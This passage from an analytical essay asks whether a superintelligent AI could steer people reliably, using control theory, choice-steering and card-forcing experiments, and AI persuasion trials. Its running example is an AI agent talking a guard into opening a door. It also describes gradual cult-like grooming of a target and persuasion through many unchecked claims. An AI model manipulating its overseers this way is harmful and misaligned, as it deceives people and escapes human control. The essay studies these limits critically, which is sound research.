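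The page's main objection is that arguments from chaos would also rule out human planning, since they assume that planning requires prediction and that chaos makes prediction impossible. Anyone who thinks chaos would stop a superintelligence has to show that humans have already found nearly all the exploitable regularities. According to the page, there is no good reason to believe this.

I find this a convincing defence of the claim that a superintelligence could outwit people, but it doesn't support the claim of near-perfect control. Humans plan successfully despite chaos, but they often fail, and no human can steer a chosen person nearly every time. An argument that chaos prevents six sigma control therefore passes the page's own test, because it is correct when applied to humans.

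The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted by a commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI, argues more specifically that speed of control, quality of prediction and power of intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very fast can therefore manage with poor predictions and weak corrections. Gwern's example is the tokamak, a fusion reactor. Its hot plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but simple systems contain it because they are fast.

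A formula shows how this trade works. Let δ be the error in the controller's measurement, λ the rate at which errors grow, and *B* the largest error that the controller is strong enough to undo. It must correct the system before the error reaches *B*, so the time between corrections can't exceed

τ = (1/λ) ln(*B*/δ).

This is the formula for the prediction horizon, with the controller's strength in place of the largest error a forecaster can tolerate. For the pole, λ is about 3.8 per second. If the person balancing it can correct an error 100 times larger than the smallest one they can detect, they can wait at most 1.2 seconds between movements. To wait twice as long, they would need a ratio of 10,000. Precision and strength can therefore make up for slowness, but doubling the wait requires squaring the ratio.

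Steering by feedback also requires corrections that act on the right thing, a limit that Gwern's summary leaves out. Even a fast, well-informed controller can't keep the pole upright if it can change only the pole's colour. AI Impacts holds, more strictly, that a controller must supply a signal of the same sort as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time. If the relevant disturbances are random molecular motions inside the brain, the controller would need to make microscopic corrections there more than once a second.

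Both conditions seem too strict. A finger can balance a pole from the bottom even when a draught disturbs the top. A controller with precise measurements can also wait several Lyapunov times before acting, according to the formula above. But the conditions are about right for dictating the brain's activity in detail, which no conversation could do.

Gwern also argues that a system that is very sensitive at some moments must be very insensitive at others, so a controller can focus on avoiding the sensitive ones. This is true of only some systems. For example, if a system repeatedly doubles a number and keeps only the fractional part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4, errors double at every step, whatever the number is.

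Weather is an example of a system that may be controllable in principle but is far from controllable in practice. *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, an essay in The Transmitter, says that early weather researchers wanted to control storms as well as forecast them. Forecasts have improved enormously since then, but nobody steers hurricanes. The essay describes chaotic systems as exceedingly hard to control, and raises the question of whether this dooms attempts to restore a disordered brain to health with drugs or electrical stimulation. A pendulum on a vibrating stand is much easier to control, because it has few moving parts and the experimenter directly controls one of them.

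### What a controller must know and be able to do

How much a controller needs to know, and how many different responses it needs, are questions with mathematical answers. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave one of the first, the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*.

Here *V* is variety, the base-2 logarithm of the number of states something can take, measured in bits. *D* is the set of disturbances, *R* the set of responses the controller can make, and *E* the set of outcomes. *K* is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a thick wall absorbs changes in temperature. Suppose a guard might raise any of eight objections (3 bits) and the agent has only two replies (1 bit). Without buffering, at least 2 bits of variety remain, so the conversation can end in at least four ways.

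In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958), Ashby related the law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much noise a correction channel can remove. But the law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances will produce different outcomes. This is often untrue of people, because one good answer may deal with several objections. Principia Cybernetica Web makes a similar point about bacteria, which cope with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing their random movement.

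An agent also has plenty of variety in what it can say, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives about 10⁴³ strings of ten words. But it may lack variety in the effects of those strings, because nearly all of them are gibberish and most of the rest would not influence the guard.

Touchette and Lloyd asked how much feedback can add to the best plan made without it. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

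*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*),

where *X* is the state of the system before the controller acts, *p*(*x*) is the probability that this state is *x*, and Σ means a sum over all possible states. If *X*′ is the state afterwards, control has reduced the uncertainty by Δ*H* = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′). Their result is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*).

The left side is the reduction achieved with feedback. Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction possible without it, from any starting probabilities. *C* is the action the controller chooses, and *I*(*X*;*C*) is the information it has gathered about the system, measured by how much its observations reduced the uncertainty about *X*. Each bit of information can therefore reduce uncertainty about the outcome by at most one extra bit.

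Suppose the guard does as he is told on half the nights and does the opposite on the other half. The agent can say either "open the door" or "keep it shut". If it can't tell which mood he is in, the door opens half the time whatever it says, so Δ*H*(open) is zero. If it can read his mood perfectly, it gains one bit, and the door always opens. The table shows the cases in between.

| How often the agent misreads his mood | Information gained | Chance that the door opens |
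|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 1% | 0.92 bits | 99% |
| 3.4 per million | 0.99993 bits | 99.9997% |

Raising the success rate on one yes-or-no decision from 90% to six sigma takes less than half a bit more information. But the agent must read the guard's mood correctly all but 3.4 times in a million, which is hard because it can't observe the mood directly.

The bound's second term allows for actions that produce the outcome whatever state the person is in. An agent that can take such an action has little or no need to observe him. For example, a convincing fire alarm may bring both the obedient guard and the contrary one out through the door. Without such an action, an agent has to get its certainty from observation, however intelligent it is.

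Touchette and Lloyd treat reducing uncertainty as necessary for control but not sufficient, because a door that always stays shut has no entropy even if the agent wants it open. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applied a version of their approach to reducing drag in turbulent flow along a wall. Drag depends on many eddies, but a controller can lower it without controlling the path of each one. Similarly, an agent that cares only about whether a guard opens a door may not need to control each of the guard's neurons.

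### The minimum flow of information

An unstable system keeps creating new uncertainty, so a controller has to keep observing it. The data-rate theorem of control theory gives the minimum rate. In its simplest form, it concerns a system whose error *x*ₙ at step *n* changes as

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *a* *x*ₙ + *u*ₙ,

where *a* is the factor by which errors grow and *u*ₙ is the controller's correction. If |*a*| is greater than 1, and the controller receives *R* bits about the system per step, it can keep the error within bounds only if

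*R* ≥ log₂|*a*|,

and in practice it needs slightly more, to allow for noise. Suppose *a* is 4 and the controller knows the error to within an interval one unit wide. A step later that interval is four units wide. Two bits are enough to say which quarter of it contains the error, so the controller can shift that quarter back to the centre and is again uncertain by one unit. With only one bit per step, the interval would be two units wide after the first step, four after the second and eight after the third.

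Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a similar condition for chaotic maps. If every action available to a controller spreads the possible states further apart, each measurement must supply at least as many bits as the uncertainty added by the action that spreads them least. For the pole, the minimum is about 5.5 bits per second, one bit for each time the lean doubles. If a system is unstable in several independent ways, the minimum is the sum of the bits required for each.

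The argument from narrow channels is strong because the theorem limits what any controller, however intelligent, can do with a given flow of information. A more intelligent agent may extract more of the information in a guard's words, but it can't extract more than the words contain.

### What a conversation can carry

*Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech carries an average of about 39 bits of information per second. Speakers of languages with less information in each syllable tend to talk faster, which brings the languages' information rates closer together. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimated that human behaviour overall, from typing to playing video games, expresses only about 10 bits per second. At the common estimate of one bit per letter of English, a guard typing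 40 words a minute would supply about 3 bits per second.

These rates are far too low for anyone, even a superintelligence, to control a brain in detail through conversation. Suppose that only one in a million of the brain's 86 billion neurons added its own independent instability, and that each of these errors doubled once a second. Keeping them all from growing would take 86,000 bits per second, over 2,000 times the rate of speech. The one-in-a-million share and the doubling time are invented, but the real values would have to be thousands of times more favourable for speech to be enough.

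The same rates are ample for steering something that changes slowly. If the agent's uncertainty about the guard's attitude towards it doubles every day, the agent needs only one bit a day under the theorem. A narrow channel is therefore a strong argument against total control of a brain, but a weak one against control of a single decision. For cases in between, the argument's strength depends on how many fast-changing things affect the decision, which nobody has measured.

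Much of what the guard says will also be useless to the agent. If he answers "No, my supervisor checks the log", his sentence carries perhaps 30 bits, most of them about his choice of words. The agent can guess that he worries about his supervisor, but not whether he would open the door if the log were missing. He may not know that himself, or he may have made up the supervisor to end the conversation. The agent would learn more if it could hear his voice or see his face.

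The agent is also limited in what it can change. Words can alter what the guard believes, what he is thinking about and how he feels about the agent. They can't by themselves make him less tired or change who else is in the building, though an agent with money or control over his surroundings could do more.

The agent can't rely on fast corrections as tokamak controllers do, because the guard sets the pace of the conversation. It may be able to do a month's worth of thinking between two of his sentences, which should make its replies much better, but it can't give him a thousand replies a second. If he puts his phone away and talks to a colleague for an hour, the agent can't measure or correct anything during that hour. In terms of Gwern's three substitutes, a conversational agent has to make up for slow control with good prediction or strong influence, the two things feedback was supposed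 to make less necessary.

The feedback loop ends when the target leaves. The logistic map became chaotic again as soon as the controller stopped, and a guard who was almost persuaded may have second thoughts after the conversation ends. This matters less if the outcome is a single act. An agent that wants a door open needs to influence the guard only until he opens it. If the agent wants him to hold a new opinion for a year, it has to keep talking to him or leave him in a state that lasts without further conversation.

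The guard can also respond to being steered by leaving. Someone balancing a pole can recover from almost any wobble that leaves the pole within reach, but not from dropping it. If even one target in a thousand hangs up early and never answers again, steering can't achieve six sigma reliability.

### Where people differ from engineered systems

Control engineers usually have equations for the machine they are controlling, or can derive them from tests. Nobody has written such equations for a person. The method of Ott and colleagues doesn't need them, because it works from measurements alone, but those measurements have to come from a system that keeps returning to nearly the same state and responds in nearly the same way each time. The guard doesn't return to the same state, because he remembers what he has heard. If a plea almost works on Monday, he may respond differently when he hears it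 again on Tuesday.

Unlike a pole, a person also has aims. Someone who notices the corrections may resist them or try to influence the agent in turn, for instance by giving false replies to see what it does. The agent then has to allow for measurements that may be deliberately false. It could adapt, and a superintelligence would probably adapt better than the guard, but theorems about passive systems don't establish how much better.

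Touchette and Lloyd derived their bound without assuming anything about the kind of system being controlled, so it holds for people as well as machines. But its terms are unknown, because nobody can say how much certainty the best open-loop message would produce in a given guard, or how many useful bits his replies contain. The theorems show what could stop an agent, but they don't give a maximum success rate for persuasion.

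### Favoured and resisted outcomes

Balancing a pole upright takes little force because upright is an equilibrium, though an unstable one. Holding the same pole at 45 degrees with one finger would take a continuous push. People may be similar. Someone torn between staying in a job and leaving it may need only a well-timed remark to go either way, and feedback is a very good way to find the right time. Someone content in the job may need continuous pressure to leave.

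A small model shows why. Let *y*ₙ be how far the agent has moved a person's opinion from its usual position by day *n*, on a scale of 100 points. Each night the opinion slides halfway back, and each day the agent can push it by at most *u* points:

*y*ₙ₊₁ = 0.5 *y*ₙ + *u*.

If *u* is 5, the opinion settles 10 points from where it started, because at that distance it drifts back 5 points each night, exactly what the agent adds each day. To hold it 60 points away, the agent would have to push by 30 points every day. The agent fails because its influence is too weak. Better measurement would not help, since this system is stable and, by the data-rate theorem, keeping it within bounds requires no information. If the agent stops pushing, the opinion returns to within 8 points of its old position in three days, even from 60 points away.

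Speed, prediction and strength can therefore substitute for one another when an agent is keeping people near a point of balance, but much less well when it is holding them where they don't want to be. Replying faster would help the agent only if each reply added to the pressure, and people probably tire of hearing the same argument.

An agent with enough time could also move the position that the person slides back to. It might do this through small changes that each meet little resistance, such as a new friend, then a grievance against the employer, then a small broken rule. Feedback would help, because the agent could pause whenever a step went badly and try another route. Cults and spy recruiters work somewhat like this with some people. But just because there is a route for one person doesn't mean there is one for everyone, and a longer route gives the target more chances to leave.

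## Experiments that steer people to a preselected response

In a few experiments, the researcher chooses a response in advance, an algorithm or a magician tries to produce it, and the researcher counts how often it occurs. The responses are trivial, such as clicking one of two squares or naming the ten of hearts. But most of these experiments report success rates instead of average shifts in opinion, so they show directly how far such steering is from six sigma.

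### Training one network to exploit another

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a general method for steering people through simple tasks. It uses two artificial neural networks. The first, the learner model, imitates people by estimating the probability of each possible next action from what a person has just done, what reward followed and what is on the screen. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it on records of people doing ordinary versions of the tasks.

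The second network, the adversary, controls what the person sees or earns. The researchers trained it on the learner model, rewarding it whenever the model responded as they wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run on human volunteers. The researchers then tested the trained adversary on new people. In the closed-loop version, the learner model received each person's actual choices as input, and the adversary used the model's internal state to select what the person would see or earn next.

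In the first task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times. After each choice they see a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice the adversary decides whether each square will pay, and it tries to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Each square has to pay on exactly 25 of the 100 choices. Without that rule the adversary could reward every choice of the target and none of the other square.

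The learner model for this task came from the choices of 484 people. Another 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

Simulations showed that the adversary rewarded the target square often at the start, then cut back to save rewards for later. Once the player had settled on the target, it used up the other square's rewards on trials when the player was unlikely to click there and see them. If the player strayed, it briefly placed more rewards on the target. Some simulated players tried the other square, found nothing and went straight back to the target, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square for the next trial, when they were back on the target.

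The adversary did only a little better against the learner model itself. Even with full access to the model's internal state, it got the model to choose the target only 76.4% of the time. The shortfall from 100% must come from the 25-reward rule, the randomness in the model's choices and any weakness in the adversary's training. A superintelligence bound by the same rule might do better by exploiting some human weakness that the learner model lacks, which is possible because the model was a very small network trained on ordinary play.

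The adversary's tactics were also specific to the kind of learner it had trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard model that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. That adversary steered Q-learners to the target 73% of the time, but the model of human players only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for humans steered Q-learners to the target only 55% of the time.

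The second task tested attention. People saw 350 shapes one after another and had to press a key for 90% of them and hold back for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and got no information about the person's responses, so this was open-loop control. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. The 139 people who saw its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is real but small, about two extra errors in 350 trials.

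The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some or all of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary returned anything from none to all of the tripled sum. One adversary tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

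A second adversary tried to make both sides' earnings equal. If a person invests *x* and gets back *r*, they finish the round with 20 − *x* + *r* and the adversary with 3*x* − *r*. These are equal when

*r* = 2*x* − 10.

An investment of 10 units therefore requires a repayment of 10, a third of the tripled sum, and the adversary returned around 30%. But if the person invests less than 5, *r* would have to be negative, so no repayment can make the shares equal. In the early rounds the adversary made large repayments on small investments, which encouraged people to invest enough for a fair split. The final gap in earnings was smaller with the adversary than with either of the other partners. The same method can therefore be used for kind aims as well as greedy ones, though neither version of the game had a single target response whose success rate could be measured.

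### The choice engineering competition

The task with two squares came from a contest for other researchers that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Governments and companies already use psychological rules of thumb to nudge people's choices. Dan and Loewenstein asked whether mathematical models of choice could do better, as physics does for bridge builders. Entrants had to bias people towards one of the two options under the 25-reward rule. They could submit either one of about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed reward schedules or a program that reacted to each choice.

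Before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein tested the idea on simulated Q-learners. The simple schedule they used for comparison put all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's rewards at the end. They also optimised schedules for Q-learning and for CATIE, a rival model that combines several habits, including repeating the last choice and occasionally exploring.

| How the schedule was designed | Fixed schedule | Schedule that reacts to choices |
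|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 55% | not tested |
| Optimised for Q-learning, the correct model | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE, the wrong model | 53% | 52% |

A designer with the wrong model of how the simulated player would respond did slightly worse than one with no model. Reacting to feedback improved the results only when the designer already had the right model.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) names a schedule based on CATIE as the most effective, and presents this as showing that mathematical models outperform intuition. That appears to be true only of the fixed schedules. The highest score in the contest went to a reactive program based on an intuition about psychology, which its designers describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam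 and Amsalem, 2025).

Their program, RaCaS, relies on people's liking for regular patterns. It first rewards every second click on the target, then every third, then every fourth and fifth, so that the player keeps discovering a slightly longer pattern. If the player tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only when the player commits to the target again. RaCaS places most of the other option's rewards on trials when the player will probably be clicking the target, or at the end.

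In tests of two versions of RaCaS, 262 people chose the target 69.8% of the time, about five percentage points more often than with the leading fixed schedule. The players were trying to collect as many rewards as possible, so the steering worked against their interests. On average, they earned no more than they would have by clicking at random. Those who divided their clicks fairly evenly found an average of 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

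People varied widely around the average. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a standardised effect of 1.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points across individual scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eight chose the target no more than half the time. An agent that needed only a majority of a person's clicks would then succeed with about seven people in eight, while one that needed a particular click would get it 70% of the time.

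A trained neural network and a hand-written pattern both reached 70%, which may mean that the reward rule makes it hard to do much better. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think a higher score is possible because they chose many of the program's settings arbitrarily, and they regard their result as a lower limit on what such a program could do.

The rule makes 70% a poor estimate of how often people can be steered in general. An employer who wants someone to use the left-hand door can lock the right-hand one or pay only people who use the left. But the players were easy to steer, because they had no prior reason to prefer either square and only a few cents depended on their choices.

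### Card forcing

Stage magicians have higher success rates. They call it "forcing" when they make a spectator pick a card the magician has chosen, usually while the spectator feels free to pick any card. In *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015), a professional magician approached people on the streets and university campuses of Vancouver and asked each person to choose a card by glancing at one as he flicked through a deck. The flick took about half a second, and he showed the target card for longer than the others.

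Of 105 people, 103 (98%) named the target card, compared with about 2% expected from random choice. Of those 103, 91% said they had chosen freely. When the magician asked 61 of them why they had picked that card, 32 had no reason and 10 gave explanations that could not be right. Most of those 10 said the card had a bright colour, even when it was black.

The 98% success rate depends on generous counting. The magician had removed the card with the same value and colour as the target, such as the ten of diamonds when he was forcing the ten of hearts. About 8% of people named the missing card, and Olson and colleagues counted these answers as successes because the people had presumably misremembered the target. If these answers are counted as failures, the rate is about 90%. The analysis also left out three trials in which the magician fumbled the cards. Leaving them out is sensible in a study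 of perception, but an agent's own mistakes count as failures of control.

The force left people very little real freedom. They could name any card, but the target was probably the only one they had seen clearly. Some said they had felt nervous and under pressure, which may have made them more compliant. But the success rate stayed high when the magician dressed casually or acted relaxed.

The same kind of force can succeed much less often. In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues, 2013), a magician tried it on 31 people in a shopping mall and succeeded with 14 (45%). Olson and colleagues attributed the difference to how long each magician showed the target card. The magician in the mall also tried the classic force, in which he times the movement of the deck so that the target card reaches the spectator's fingers just as they take a card. This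 worked on 17 people (55%).

Shalom and colleagues then showed 20 people in a laboratory films of a magician flicking through decks. Participants chose the card that was visible for longest 21% of the time. Small differences in timing did not affect the chance of selection for cards shown for less than 120 milliseconds. Between 120 and 200 milliseconds, extra time raised a card's chance to about 10% without making people feel any less free. Cards shown for more than 200 milliseconds had a much higher chance, but people then reported that something had forced their choice. On film, at least, people noticed the force when it was strong enough to be reliable. People felt much freer in the live shows, which may be why the magician in Vancouver could use a strong force without arousing suspicion.

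Deliberation weakens some forces too. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) describes a force in which a magician lays four cards face down in a row and asks a spectator to push one forward. The third card from the spectator's left is the easiest to reach, and 52% of people chose it, about twice the 25% expected by chance. The force worked less well when the magician reminded people that they were making a decision.

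A magician could in principle combine unreliable forces into a reliable routine. Of the 31 people in the mall, both forces worked on 8, almost exactly as many as expected if the two succeeded independently, and at least one worked on 23. But 31 people are too few to establish independence, even for two forces. And, as with repeated requests, a spectator who had seen several tricks fail would surely become suspicious.

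When a force failed in the mall, the magician used sleight of hand to produce the card the spectator had actually chosen, and none of the 31 people noticed. *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* describes forces ranging from techniques that always give the desired result to others that only make it likely. Magicians can make an outcome certain by letting the spectator choose freely and ensuring that the choice doesn't affect the outcome. An agent that wants a door open can do the same if it has another way to open the door, but not if it needs the guard himself to decide to open it.

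### Inputs that bypass argument

Card forces work partly through perception, since people choose what they have seen. Researchers have also looked for inputs that act directly on perception or the brain, without offering a reason or reward. According to *A framework for using magic to study the mind*, cues too faint to notice influence behaviour reliably, but their effects tend to be small.

Some of this work began with a weakness in computer vision. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition network label a cat as a dog. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) designed similar alterations using only networks, then showed the altered photographs to people for about a fifteenth of a second each. The alterations pushed people's answers towards the same wrong category as the network's.

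Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, for example of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the researchers had altered towards "cat" more than half the time, though only slightly more than half when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Nobody was persuaded that the vase was a cat. The researchers needed no information about the individuals they tested, so the effect transfers well between people, but it is very weak.

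Gaziv and colleagues (2023) got much stronger effects by using a better model of human vision: networks trained to resist image tampering. Alterations that fool such a network tend to look meaningful to people as well. These alterations often made people report a category chosen in advance, even though the changes were small compared with the difference between two ordinary photographs. Alterations of the same size made with standard networks hardly affected people.

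Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did something similar with language. They scanned the brains of five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences, and used the language model GPT-2 to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network, the brain areas that respond to words and grammar. The predictions correlated with the actual responses at about 0.38. The researchers then searched a very large collection of text for sentences predicted to produce an unusually strong or weak response, and showed them to three new people.

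Across the new readers as a group, sentences chosen to increase the network's activity produced nearly twice the response of ordinary sentences, and those chosen to suppress it produced almost none. The sentences that increased activity were mostly odd or slightly ungrammatical, such as "Buy sell signals remains a particular", while those that suppressed it were plain and predictable. The method therefore controlled activity deep in language processing, even in people whose data the model had not been trained on. But it only changed how hard the brain worked at reading, and the experiment did not control what the readers believed or did next.

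In people with photosensitive epilepsy, lights that flash roughly 3 to 30 times a second can trigger a seizure, no matter how hard the person tries to resist. In December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* showed red and blue flashes about 12 times a second, and ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital. Some of them may have had anxiety rather than seizures. Broadcasters have since adopted limits on flashing images.

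Only about one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, so the flashes would fail on nearly anyone if the agent couldn't choose its target. Even in a susceptible person, they can only cause a seizure, which may stop a guard from doing his job but won't make him unlock a door.

### How far these results are from six sigma

The table lists the experiments that give a success rate for a definite response. The last column is each failure rate divided by 3.4 per million. The rates are for individual responses in the first three rows, laboratory choices in the row for filmed cards, and people in the remaining rows.

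| Task | Freedom left to the person | Baseline | Success rate | Failures compared with six sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares, neural adversary | Either square, 100 times | 50% | 70% | 88,000 times as many |
| Two squares, RaCaS | Either square, 100 times | 50% | 69.8% | 89,000 |
| Errors in the attention task | Press or hold back, 350 times | 2.7% | 3.3% | 284,000 |
| Card shown longest on film | Any card in the film | 2% | 21% | 233,000 |
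| Visual card force in the mall | Any card glimpsed | 2% | 45% | 161,000 |
| Classic card force in the mall | Any card within reach | 2% | 55% | 133,000 |
| Four cards in a row | Any of the four | 25% | 52% | 141,000 |
| Card force in Vancouver | Any card glimpsed, with only one clearly visible | 2% | 98% | 5,600 |

Even the best result has a failure rate 5,600 times that of six sigma, and it comes from the task in which people could see only one option properly. If all 105 participants in Vancouver had named the target, the rule of three would have shown only that the force failed less than about 3% of the time. None of the participants in these experiments had a strong reason to choose anything other than what the experimenter wanted, so the rates are little evidence of how people would respond to requests they wanted to refuse.

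### Is the brain an insecure system?

Eliezer Yudkowsky would not find these figures very reassuring. In a dialogue between a sceptic and a computer security veteran, he lists attacks on computers that sound impossible but that researchers have carried out. One team recovered a phone's secret key by filming the power light of speakers plugged into the same USB hub. In another attack, called Rowhammer, a program reads memory cells so quickly that it flips bits in neighbouring cells, which may hold data the program has no permission to change.

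When the sceptic says that a person can always just refuse, the veteran replies that an attacker need not confront a person's stubbornness directly. It can treat the brain as a machine made of parts and look for a way around. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. A system is secure only if no input can put it into a forbidden state, such as accepting an invalid argument or harming itself.
2. People get into such states all the time, so brains are not secure.
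3. A superintelligence would understand the brain far better than we do, and could search through far more possible inputs than anyone could guard against.
4. It would therefore find inputs that lead a person to do something useful to it.

Dezfouli and colleagues built an adversary that found tactics nobody had programmed into it, and Gaziv and colleagues found more powerful images when they searched with a better model. People are poor judges of whether someone is steering them, as most of those who named the forced card in Vancouver believed they had chosen freely. A feeling of resolve is therefore weak evidence of safety, and Yudkowsky's veteran adds that an agent might even want its target to feel immune, because someone who feels immune will keep talking to it.

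It is less clear that searching harder would lead to control. A hand-written program based on one idea about patterns steered people as well as the trained network did, so these contests do not show that a lack of computing power limited the designers. Full access to the learner model's internal state raised the network's success rate by only six percentage points. The argument also supports only the conclusion that the agent would get something useful, not whatever it wanted.

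Computers are also easier to attack reliably, because an attacker can buy the same model of phone as the target's, try thousands of inputs on it, reset it after each failure and use only the one that works. There is no such copy of a person, so the learner model served as a substitute, and the adversary's success rate fell from 76% to 70% when it moved from the model to real people. A designer with a bad substitute would do much worse, as the simulations with the wrong model showed.

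Security researchers distinguish crashing a program from making it run instructions of the attacker's choice, which is usually much harder. Flashing lights are the nearest known equivalent of a crash in the human brain. The altered images and selected sentences have subtler effects on perception or brain activity, but no one has turned either into a way to make people carry out an arbitrary act.

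These experiments don't prove that reliable steering is impossible. The learner models had at most ten units in their main layer, the language experiment used a model from 2019, and the searches covered only squares, shapes, repayments, photographs and short sentences. A superintelligence could search with a far better model of people and learn from every reply over months of conversation. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to assume that an untested kind of input is safe, but it doesn't include a failure rate. The inputs tested so far fail thousands of times too often for six sigma.

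## How far a conversation moves people

Most worries about persuasive AI concern ordinary conversation, not altered photographs or forced cards. Researchers have also tested conversation more thoroughly than any other channel, in trials involving about a hundred thousand people in total.

### How a persuasion trial works

In a typical trial, participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a conversation with a partner who either argues for the statement or, in the control group, discusses something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, adjusting for each person's first rating.

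Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 40, and the treatment group finishes at 54 and the control group at 41. The effect is 13 points, not 14, because ratings would have risen by a point anyway. Answering a question can itself make people reconsider, so without a control group, researchers would attribute that change to the persuader. Random assignment matters because people who choose to talk to a persuader may already be more open to persuasion.

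Researchers often call these points "percentage points", which is easy to misread. An effect of 13 percentage points on a rating scale means that the conversation moved ratings by 13 points on average, not that 13% of people changed sides. Many of the trials are preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting the data, so they could not quietly choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

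### AI against expert persuaders

The trials Clark reported come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which describes four preregistered experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. Three experiments concerned ten British policy questions, and the fourth concerned donations to charity. Participants typed messages to a partner, usually for about 15 minutes, without being told whether the partner was a person or an AI.

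The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Debaters practised on real participants beforehand, canvassers received the issues a week in advance, and the best-performing experts could win £1,000.

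The AI systems still moved people more than the human persuaders did. In the first two experiments, they shifted people's ratings by an average of 13.9 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller than theirs. In a later experiment, the canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI did. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that no individual human persuader did better than the AI, and the AI was more persuasive in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants they examined.

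They also report something closer to a success rate. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. That is a strong result for 15 minutes of typing, but the AI still failed with 52% of these opponents, even though success only required moving them to the other side of a rating scale. Some of the 48% may also have changed sides without being persuaded, since ratings drift.

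To find out why the AI was better, the researchers limited its messages to about the length the debaters wrote and delayed them by about as long as the debaters took. They also gave some debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
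|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. It made far fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved people. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

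The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

I find this explanation fairly convincing, but the experiment didn't vary the number of claims on its own. The restriction changed the length, speed and content of the messages together. The rules may also have exaggerated the AI's speed advantage, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, whereas a real campaigner could do both.

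If the AI's lead comes mainly from quantity, it is weak evidence of what a deeper understanding of people would add. Individual ability also varied little within each group of human persuaders, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, which suggests that skill matters much less in a short written conversation than in chess. A superintelligence might have kinds of skill that no human has, but the trial provides no evidence that getting better at the human kinds makes a persuader much more effective.

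### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

Earlier studies, taken together, had found no such lead. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined the studies that directly compared persuasive messages from language models and people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would be half a point, and the top of the interval would be a little over two points.

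The two results conflict less than they seem to. A meta-analysis averages over old and new models, and over whichever people each study recruited. More importantly, comparing one written message with another removes most of the AI's advantage in speed. When Hackenburg and colleagues removed that advantage, the AI only tied with good human persuaders, roughly in line with the earlier studies.

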